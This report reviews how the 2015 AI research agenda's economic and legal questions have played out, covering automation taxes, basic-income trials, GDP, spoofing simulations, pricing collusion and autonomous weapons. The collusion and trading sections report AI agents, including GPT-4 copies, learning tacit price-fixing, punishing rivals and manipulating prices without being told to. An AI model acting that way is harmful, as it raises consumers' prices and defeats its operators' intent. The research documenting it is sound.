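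It is too early to check newer forecasts in the same way. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The fall of about 11 per cent that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured among young workers in exposed jobs took three and a half years. That is much slower than the pace Amodei described, but his forecast runs until 2030.

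## Income without work, and how to measure an automated economy

Russell and colleagues also asked how governments could help people who had lost work to machines. They listed better schooling, apprenticeships, public works, changes to the minimum wage and a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They suspected that gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the usual measure of how rich a country is, would be a poor guide to policy in a heavily automated economy.

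AI has not caused mass unemployment, so nobody has tried these policies under the conditions Russell and colleagues had in mind. The evidence comes from economic theory, trials of cash payments, and people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

### Taxing automation to pay for redistribution

One of the 2015 grants, for $76,318, went to Michael Webb of Stanford to work out how best to change taxes and subsidies during the transition to a fully automated economy. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy* (2023) describes the tension he wanted to study. As machines replace more people, more of them need support, and those who still earn must pay higher taxes. But technological progress depends on human effort, which higher taxes generally reduce, so redistribution could slow the growth that funds it.

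Suppose an economy has 100 adults, and each one without a job receives 40 per cent of an average worker's pay. If 10 are out of work, the other 90 must pay 4.4 per cent of their earnings in tax to fund this. With 50 out of work the tax rate is 40 per cent, and with 70 it is 93 per cent, at which hardly anyone would work. If machines double what each remaining worker earns and the payment stays the same, the last two rates fall to 20 and 47 per cent. Fast growth therefore makes the payments easier to fund, as long as the government can tax it.

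Webb's best-known later paper compared job descriptions with the text of AI patents, and other economists developed the tax theory. They started from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should tax incomes or spending but not machines, because a tax on machines makes production wasteful. The result assumes that the government can tax every kind of income separately, but in practice it cannot tax a clerk and an engineer on the same salary at different rates.

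*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models workers who choose an occupation when young and cannot change it later. A robot tax raises the wages of people already stuck in routine jobs, which justifies some loss of efficiency. Once they retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people chose their occupations knowing about the robots. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, puts the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value and shows that this rate may fall as automation advances. A tax of that size could not support a largely jobless population.

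A stronger argument for taxing machines more is that governments already tax workers heavily. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes took between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of the return to labour, but only about 5 per cent of the return to equipment and software.

Suppose, for example, that a clerk would do a job for $42,000 after tax. Taxes take 30 per cent of what her employer pays, so she costs $60,000. A program that does the same work costs $50,000 before tax, or about $52,600 if tax makes up 5 per cent of the total. The employer buys the program and saves $7,400, while the government loses $15,400 in revenue. If the clerk's time is worth $42,000 to her elsewhere, society is $8,000 worse off, because it has used $50,000 of resources to replace $42,000 of work.

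At a 30 per cent tax the program would cost $71,400, and the employer would keep the clerk. But the employer would still replace her with a program that cost $20,000 before tax, because it would cost only $28,600 with the tax. Society would gain $22,000 from that switch, and the government would collect $8,600 that it could use to compensate her. In this example, equal taxes prevent only the automation that would make society worse off. If she could find no other work, her time would be worth less than $42,000 to her, and society would gain less from either program.

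The imbalance also matters for public finances. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) points out that if income shifts from wages to capital, the present tax system will collect a shrinking share of a growing economy just as income support becomes more expensive.

A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, and software makes that difficult. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, charged at the point of sale. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and developers already count them to bill customers. The tax would be easier to collect than one on robots, but it would treat a program that helps a nurse the same as one that replaces her. A company that ran a free model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether.

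### Trials of a guaranteed income

The AI industry helped fund the largest American guaranteed income trial of recent years. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a non-profit, according to the University of Toronto Department of Economics. For *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, with household incomes averaging about $29,900, from cities and rural counties around Dallas and Chicago. From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group.

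The revised results, from January 2026, compare the two groups:

| Outcome | Effect of receiving $1,000 instead of $50 a month |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | About 1.3 fewer a week |
| Employment | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Own income, leaving out the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Household income, leaving out the payments | About $3,200 a year lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer, compared with 7.8 in the control group |

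Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For each extra dollar of payments, the household earned about 28 cents less. People used the time mainly for leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one, and they did not find better jobs.

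Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, including rent, transport and food, according to CBS News. They spent smaller amounts on durable goods and education. Their well-being rose in the first year but had returned to the control group's level by the second, even though the payments continued.

Both sides of the American argument can use these figures. South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas have banned local guaranteed-income programmes, partly on the ground that they discourage work, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. People in the trial did work less, but only by about 5 per cent, and Vivalt and colleagues calculate that this reduces tax revenue only modestly.

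Finland tested a basic income on unemployed people, who are closer to the group the agenda was concerned with. In 2017 and 2018 its social insurance agency paid 2,000 randomly chosen people on unemployment benefit €560 a month, and let them keep it if they found work. The control group was about 173,000 others on the same benefit. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but a change in the benefit rules that year makes the cause uncertain. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the control group. However, fewer than a third of recipients and a fifth of the control group answered that survey, and happier people may have been more likely to reply.

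Such trials are good evidence of how people use extra money while most of their neighbours work. They show much less about an economy in which few people work. The money came from outside, so nobody in Dallas paid higher taxes for it, and it went to too few people to change local wages or rents. Recipients also knew that it would stop after three years, when they would need a job again, and the American researchers noticed them searching harder for work as the end approached.

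A trial in rural Kenya addresses some of this. The charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. After about two years, economists studying the trial found no overall fall in work, though many people had moved from wage labour to running small businesses. Even in this trial, the money comes from abroad. The much-debated fall in hours would also matter far less in the economy the agenda imagined, because machines would do nearly all the work.

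### Whether people flourish without jobs

Russell and colleagues wrote that unemployment "is not the same as leisure" and asked which policies could break its link with unhappiness. They pointed to aristocrats in antiquity and citizens of present-day Qatar as people who did not need to work. Neither comparison is very helpful, because aristocrats had high status by birth and most Qatari men do have jobs, usually in the public sector.

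The link between work and well-being is well established. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans through the 1980s for *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction far more than the loss of income could explain. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues separated the effects of work and income in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They gave some refugees weekly cash and others paid work of equal value. Work improved mental well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

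But people in a refugee camp have little else to do, and other studies suggest that much of the harm of being out of work depends on what society expects. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, even though their days hardly changed and they still had no job. This was apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to work. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt people in Britain less where more of those around them were also unemployed.

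If this holds for automation, the first people to lose their work would suffer more than those who lose it after unemployment has become normal. A basic income would replace their wages but not their social status. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* comes close to this point by citing research finding that long working hours signal high status in the United States but not in Europe.

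Another possibility is to share out the remaining work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues reported in *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019) that British people who moved from no job to one of eight hours a week or less gained about as much in mental health as those who moved to full-time work. People who choose short hours may differ from those who have no choice, but the result suggests that governments could preserve much of the mental health benefit of work with far fewer hours.

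### What governments and AI companies have proposed

No national government appears to have introduced a basic income or a general tax on automation in response to AI. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. No country came closer to one than South Korea, which that year reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation.

One relevant US policy, adopted for other reasons, puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows at 5 per cent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to all working-age adults and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies, but concedes that they grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

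American politicians have proposed much more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge big AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent. The money would fund jobs in building, child care and elderly care, much like the public works in the 2015 agenda. If the companies' combined AI revenue were $200 billion a year, 3 per cent would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. By comparison, one percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people.

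Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, gives estimates for a fund of around $7 trillion that would pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $1,000 per person annually. This is as much as participants in the OpenResearch trial received each month, and the estimate assumes that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges.

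The idea has support outside the left. President Trump planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies in June, although there was no legal mechanism for them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). On the same assumptions as Sanders's fund, that would pay each American about $100 a year. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may be trying to protect themselves against regulation and Chinese competition.

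OpenAI published a 13-page set of proposals in April, including taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic's plan followed in June, and its recommendations depend on how high unemployment rises. At about 5 per cent, it recommends training grants, tax credits for firms that keep their staff, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At 10 per cent, it would add longer unemployment benefits and rules to slow the pace at which firms replace people. If unemployment exceeds historical peaks, Anthropic considers a basic income, wealth funds and levies on AI use, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Dario Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, as Fortune (2026) reports.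 Anthropic has also promised $200 million for research on such policies, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Both the House bill and Anthropic's plan use the unemployment rate as their main trigger. So far the clearest sign of AI's effect has been weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to it, which can go on for years without changing the national unemployment rate much. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income.

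The agenda's policy question has therefore become a real dispute, much as Russell and colleagues framed it. Research has not settled the question, and none of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people pay for finished goods and services. Wikipedia is free, so it adds almost nothing to GDP however many people read it. Advertisers pay for social media, but statisticians treat advertising as a cost of producing other things, and they don't count the users' enjoyment. AI can also make GDP fall. If someone gets good legal advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a solicitor $300, GDP drops by $300, even though only the solicitor is worse off.

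Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the missing value in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019). They offered people different sums to give up Facebook for a month. The sum at which half would accept was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. To discourage careless answers, they held some randomly chosen participants to their choices.

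In larger surveys without that check, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps. The figure for search engines was more than half the median personal income, so it is best read as a sign that people cannot imagine life without them. Brynjolfsson and other colleagues then proposed GDP-B, which adds such benefits to GDP. Counting Facebook alone would have raised measured American growth by between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year.

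Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to AI in 2025. They estimated that American users would want an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month, or roughly $97 billion a year across about 82 million users. That was many times what the leading developers earned from it in the United States.

The amount people would accept to give up a product can be a misleading measure of its benefit when they use it only because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues showed this with American students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). A typical student wanted $59 to stop using TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the university, including themselves, stop at the same time. GDP-B would count TikTok as a benefit even though many of its users would prefer that nobody had it.

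GDP per head also doesn't show who gets the income. Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each, and machines then double total output. GDP per head doubles even if nine of the ten lose half their pay and the tenth, who owns the machines, collects $775,000.

Official statisticians have been slow to change how they measure the economy. The rules for national accounts that the United Nations adopted in 2025 count data as an asset and list AI as a separate kind of software, but they still leave free services out of GDP. The longer survey included a question about a general fall in prices, but American consumer prices have risen considerably since 2015.

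### Productivity and labour's share of income

The dispute over measurement in 2026 is mostly about figures that statisticians have published for decades. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since 1947.

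Brynjolfsson had argued in February that AI was starting to raise measured productivity, which grew by an estimated 2.7 per cent in 2025. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) had forecast very little effect. He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over about 4.6 per cent of tasks, by value, and cut their cost by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. His inputs came from studies of 2023 models, which were far less capable than today's, so the forecast now looks too low as an estimate of what AI could do. But most American businesses still do not use AI, and 2.1 per cent growth would not be unusual without it.

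Despite their differences, both men signed a statement in July calling for urgent preparation. It had more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The other disputed figure is labour's share of income. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' wages and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income (the total income from producing GDP) in the third quarter of 2026. One percentage point of that income is more than $300 billion a year.

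AI could reduce labour's share of income by replacing workers, or by sending more income to the owners of chips, data centres and models. But most of the decline since 1970 happened before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies. Part of the recent fall may also reflect how the figure is calculated. Gross income includes the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips need replacing after only a few years. A data centre boom can therefore push down labour's share even if no worker's pay falls. The evidence that AI was responsible would be stronger if labour's share fell more in the industries that use AI most, after subtracting the cost of replacing equipment from income.

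## Trading algorithms, pricing algorithms and market power

Economists suspect that a few dominant companies are partly to blame for labour's shrinking share of income. In 2015, people were already asking whether AI would make companies more dominant, but Russell and colleagues left that question out of their agenda that year. They asked only which markets AI could disrupt by predicting how people and markets behave. They named finance, insurance and consumer markets, and suggested looking for complicated markets that are very profitable for anyone who understands them.

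*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* asked why software industries tend to be "winner-take-all", so that one firm ends up with most of the customers, and what works against this. Its examples were the low cost of copying software, which favours a dominant firm, and the low cost of starting a company, which helps rivals. It also asked whether existing competition law would adapt well enough or governments would need a new framework.

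Only the question about finance received funding. The Future of Life Institute listed three economic topics in its call for proposals, all about labour, and none of the 2015 grants funded a study of competition law.

### Simulated traders and fake orders

The $200,000 finance grant went to Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who worked with the finance professor Uday Rajan. Programs already dominated trading in many assets, at speeds no human could follow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System*, the project would simulate markets to search for weaknesses and use the results to design better rules. Real trading programs were hard to study directly because, as Wellman (2016) noted in his talk *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, their owners keep the methods secret.

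Wellman's group did its most detailed work on spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before anybody can accept them. An exchange publishes its order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. A large number of buy orders suggests that the price will rise, so a spoofer who wants to sell places fake buy orders, sells at the higher price and cancels the fake orders. Congress outlawed the practice in 2010. In May of that year American shares had briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had allegedly placed some $200 million of orders and changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Researchers have since questioned whether he caused the crash.

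In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market in which 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one security. Some traders ignore the order book and ask for a random profit margin. Others use recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to succeed, then choose the price with the highest expected profit.

Suppose a learning trader values a share at $100. It estimates that a bid of $97 has a 90 per cent chance of success and a bid of $98 a 95 per cent chance. The expected profits are $2.70 and $1.90, so it bids $97. A spoofer then fills the order book with bids at $97 that never go through. The trader counts them as failures and lowers its estimate for $97 to 60 per cent, which cuts the expected profit to $1.80. It bids $98 instead, and the price rises.

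The researchers used game theory to determine how many traders would learn from the book, because the results would mean little if they had chosen the number themselves. They gave the traders 11 strategies, ran the market 20,000 times for each combination they examined, and recorded the average profits. Then they looked for an equilibrium, a mix of strategies in which no trader could earn more by switching to another of the 11.

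Without a spoofer, traders in most of these markets learned from the order book, which generally made prices more accurate. A spoofer could then push prices up with fake orders. A longer paper with the same title, by Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), reports that in the smaller markets the traders who learned from the order book lost 184 units of profit on average, while the other traders gained 19. The net loss is just under 1 per cent of the most that traders in such a market could have gained. The spoofer itself gained little, earning about 2 per cent more in the smaller markets and about 9 per cent more in the larger ones than it would have made from the same trades without fake orders.

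When traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them used the order book. In most markets some still did, because the information was worth having despite the fake orders, so spoofers still had traders to deceive. Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the exchange hides the best one or two prices on each side of the book, so a spoofer must place fake orders further from the current price and cannot easily see when a fake order is about to be filled. This made spoofing rarer in most settings. Ordinary traders benefited where the security's value was fairly stable, but not where it changed quickly and they needed fresh information. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found that spoofing is much less profitable, and less harmful, in markets with many orders.

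It is hard to say how much of this the 2015 grant paid for, since Wang and Wellman thank the US National Science Foundation for funding. In September 2023, Wellman told a Senate hearing that intent needs a definition that works for AI systems, according to Michigan Engineering's *Senate testimony* (2023). American law defines manipulation by intent, but the owner of a program that learns spoofing by trial and error may not have intended any manipulation. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, concluded that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange would help programs learn to spoof.

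### What worries financial regulators

Regulators have raised the same concern. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that a trading program might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without its managers intending this or knowing about it.

More often, regulators worry about herding. Ten funds that rely on the same model may all sell at once, whereas if each used a different model, some would buy while others sold. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators for the G20 countries, raised this danger in October 2025, according to ShareCafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*. Canada's securities regulators have made a similar point, as Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability* reports. In an April 2026 letter described in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks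 to Financial System*, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was testing how AI agents might herd.

So far these are mostly fears about the future. A 2024 survey by the Bank and its sister regulator found that only 2 per cent of financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The Bank's committee on financial stability expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*.

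By July the Bank's most prominent concerns had shifted to a possible bubble in share prices, cyberattacks, and the complex and opaque debts of AI companies (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*). In 2015 Russell and colleagues expected AI to disrupt finance by predicting markets, but by 2026 the Bank was at least as worried about investors who had bet too much on AI.

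### How pricing programs learn to collude

It is illegal for two shops to agree to keep prices high. Economists had long thought that rivals would struggle to keep prices high without talking to each other, because each could gain by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs could keep prices high without communicating.

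The pricing programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the total future profit from charging each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged last time. At first it mostly tries prices at random. After each round it adjusts the relevant estimate slightly to reflect the result, and over time it experiments less and relies more on the table.

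In a simple example, two petrol stations each earn $150 a day if both charge a high price and $100 if they compete. A dollar tomorrow is worth 95 cents today, so charging the high price for ever is worth 150/0.05, or $3,000. One station's pricing program tries undercutting and earns $180 that day. The other station's program responds with a low price, and the first station earns $90, $110 and $130 over the next three days before both return to the high price. The first station has gained $30 and then lost $120, so undercutting is worth about $2,920 in today's money. If the program's table of estimated values had put both choices at $3,000, and the program moves an entry a tenth of the way towards each new result, the entry for undercutting drops to $2,992. The entry for the high price stays at $3,000, so the program keeps the high price next time.

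Each program learned to punish undercutting because doing so was profitable against the other, though nobody had programmed either to do it. Calvano and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to cut its price after learning had finished. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both returned to roughly their earlier prices within several rounds.

They measured collusion by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards those of a perfect cartel:

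Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If each petrol station earned $142.50 a day, Δ would be 42.5/50, or 85 per cent. Calvano and colleagues found the same Δ in their main experiment, which had two sellers. Δ fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel replied in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that real companies could not learn this way. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that some high prices come from programs that stop experimenting too early, not from a learned threat of punishment.

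Language models largely removed the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, the models settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in wording had a large effect on prices, which were lower when the researchers told the models that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

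These were identical models competing with each other, which is the easiest case for collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, reports that similar agents priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 per cent when some agents were more patient than others and to 7 per cent when they had different data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion.

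Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found some evidence from real markets in a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted the software. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, but it matches the theory's prediction.

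Trading programs can also collude. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments in which Q-learning programs trade on private information about an asset. Together they earn more if each trades cautiously, because aggressive trading reveals the information. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. With a lot of noise, they learned to avoid aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses. More sophisticated programs, which could plan ahead, learned to push a price up together and sell to investors who followed the trend.

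Such results are a less credible guide to real markets than Goldstein believes. Goldstein's reasoning is that a program cannot distinguish a laboratory from the field, and programs may behave identically in both. But a real market contains many kinds of trader and rules that change, and the work on language models suggests that such variety matters.

### Rents and the law on price-fixing

American law forbids agreements to fix prices. If two programs separately learn to keep prices high, it is not obvious that any agreement exists. This problem did not arise in the biggest case so far because the companies involved shared data.

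RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software used private information from competing landlords, and tenants soon sued. The US Department of Justice and eight states also sued in August 2024. In December 2024 White House economists estimated that such software raised rents by an average of $70 a month in buildings that used it.

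RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on data at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. More than two dozen landlords, including Greystar, the largest in the country, agreed to pay tenants over $141 million in total.

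Using the same pricing software is not enough to break the law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program, because the program did not pool the hotels' confidential data and the guests who sued no longer argued that the hotels had conspired.

States have therefore written new rules. Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and it also prohibits coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations. The law makes it easier for lawsuits over such conduct to get past their first stage.

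Neither law clearly covers the case Calvano and colleagues studied, in which each seller runs its own program. Goldstein suggests that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. But a ban on high prices that arise without an agreement would be hard to obey, since a seller can't always tell whether its program has learned to collude or has found what customers will pay. A regulator could instead test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, much as Wellman's group tested trading rules.

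The survey's question about competition law was therefore a good one, and existing law has handled shared data better than independent learning. Others were already examining the issue. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged an online poster seller with using algorithms to carry out a price-fixing agreement, and that year the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described how programs might collude without any agreement.

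### Chips, clouds and models

The survey's other question, about winner-take-all markets, was based on the assumption that software is cheap to copy. A model's files are cheap to copy, but the service that customers buy is not. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and every answer it gives uses expensive chips. Companies that supply the computing can therefore have market power.

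The table gives estimates of market share for three parts of the industry. The figures for cloud computing come from Synergy Research Group, and those for models from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

| Market | Leading suppliers | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | Nvidia, roughly 80 per cent | At least 6,400 |
| Language models sold to businesses, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 per cent | At least 2,770 |
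| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29, Microsoft 20, Google 13 per cent | At least 1,410 |

The last column shows the measure that American competition authorities use to assess mergers, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Chips are by far the most concentrated of the three. Nvidia kept more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit in its 2026 financial year, a sign that customers had few alternatives. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

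The market for models is also concentrated, but no company has secured a permanent lead. Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share at 50 per cent in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12, but the leader changed within two years. The price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT also fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025.

Cloud computing looks like the most competitive market in the table, but the cloud providers also own shares in the developers that buy from them. The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and reported in January 2025 that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. Financial regulators worry about firms relying on the same few suppliers. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April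 Warning* puts the top three cloud providers' share of financial firms' AI infrastructure at 73 per cent. The figure appears to come from the 2024 survey of British firms, where it is the top three's share of all the cloud providers that firms named, so it does not measure how much computing they supply.

Competition authorities have done more about how AI products reach customers than about chips. In September 2025 an American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred the company from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to threaten Google's position. Both sides appealed. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend a rule that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.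 Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger it could review.

These cases mostly concern power that the companies gained before the AI boom, in search, messaging and cloud services. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) correctly anticipated a dispute over competition law, but it focused on market power in software, and much of that power turned out to be in hardware. The survey mentions specialised hardware only in a passage on superintelligence, which notes that several projects are more likely to advance together if none of them needs it. Applying that remark to ordinary markets would have given a researcher in 2015 good reason to study Nvidia.

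## Whether autonomous weapons can be defined and banned

In the legal part of their agenda, Russell and colleagues gave more space to autonomous weapons than to any other subject. They asked whether the weapons could comply with the laws of war, whether a ban could be defined and enforced, who would be accountable for what the weapons did, and what "meaningful human control" meant in practice. They also asked whether such weapons would start battles by accident, appeal to oppressors and terrorists, or make leaders more willing to fight.

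The dispute over autonomous weapons had already begun when the agenda appeared in January 2015. Campaigners had called for a ban in 2012, and diplomats in Geneva had held their first meeting on the subject in May 2014. The agenda therefore deserves little credit for including the subject and is better judged by its individual questions.

### One convoy under the laws of war

Suppose a commander wants to stop lorries from carrying shells to the front. She has a drone that can circle over a road for hours and dive on any vehicle its software recognises as a military lorry. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, limit how she may use it.

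Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95 per cent of military lorries and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for military. On a supply road near the front, with 50 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, it would pick out about 48 targets, with about a one in ten chance that any of them was civilian. On a motorway with 5 military lorries and 2,000 civilian ones, it would pick out about 25 targets, and about 20 of them would be civilian. These invented figures show why nobody can certify a weapon as lawful without knowing where the army will use it.

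Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a lorry full of shells stops beside a bus queue, destroying the shells might save a town on the eve of an enemy offensive but would achieve nothing an hour after a ceasefire. A drone's camera would show the same picture in both cases.

Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a time and a weapon that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if circumstances change. A pilot who was about to attack a lorry and saw people queuing for a bus nearby could wait until the lorry had left the village. An autonomous drone would have to detect the queue itself, or someone able to stop it would have to be watching.

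The commander can deal with much of this before launch. She makes most of the legal judgments herself if she sends the drone for half an hour over a road that the army has closed to civilians, but leaves them to software if she sends it over a city for a day. The answer to the agenda's first question therefore depends on where and for how long the weapon is used. Automatic guns on warships have defended against incoming missiles since 1980 with few legal objections, because little else at sea flies like a missile, but nobody has shown that a machine could make the necessary judgments in a crowded city.

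### Which weapons count as autonomous

Two existing loitering munitions, which fly around until they find a target and then crash into it, show why the definition matters. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, detects radar signals and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library, without an operator choosing the target. An operator chooses the American Switchblade's target by watching its video.

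| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Harpy | Switchblade |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | It selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
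| British military doctrine (2017) | It can understand "higher-level intent and direction" | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Chinese position paper (2018) | Nobody can intervene or stop it, and it learns as it goes, among other features | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Geneva expert text (September 2026) | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention | Autonomous | Not autonomous, unless its software can also choose targets |

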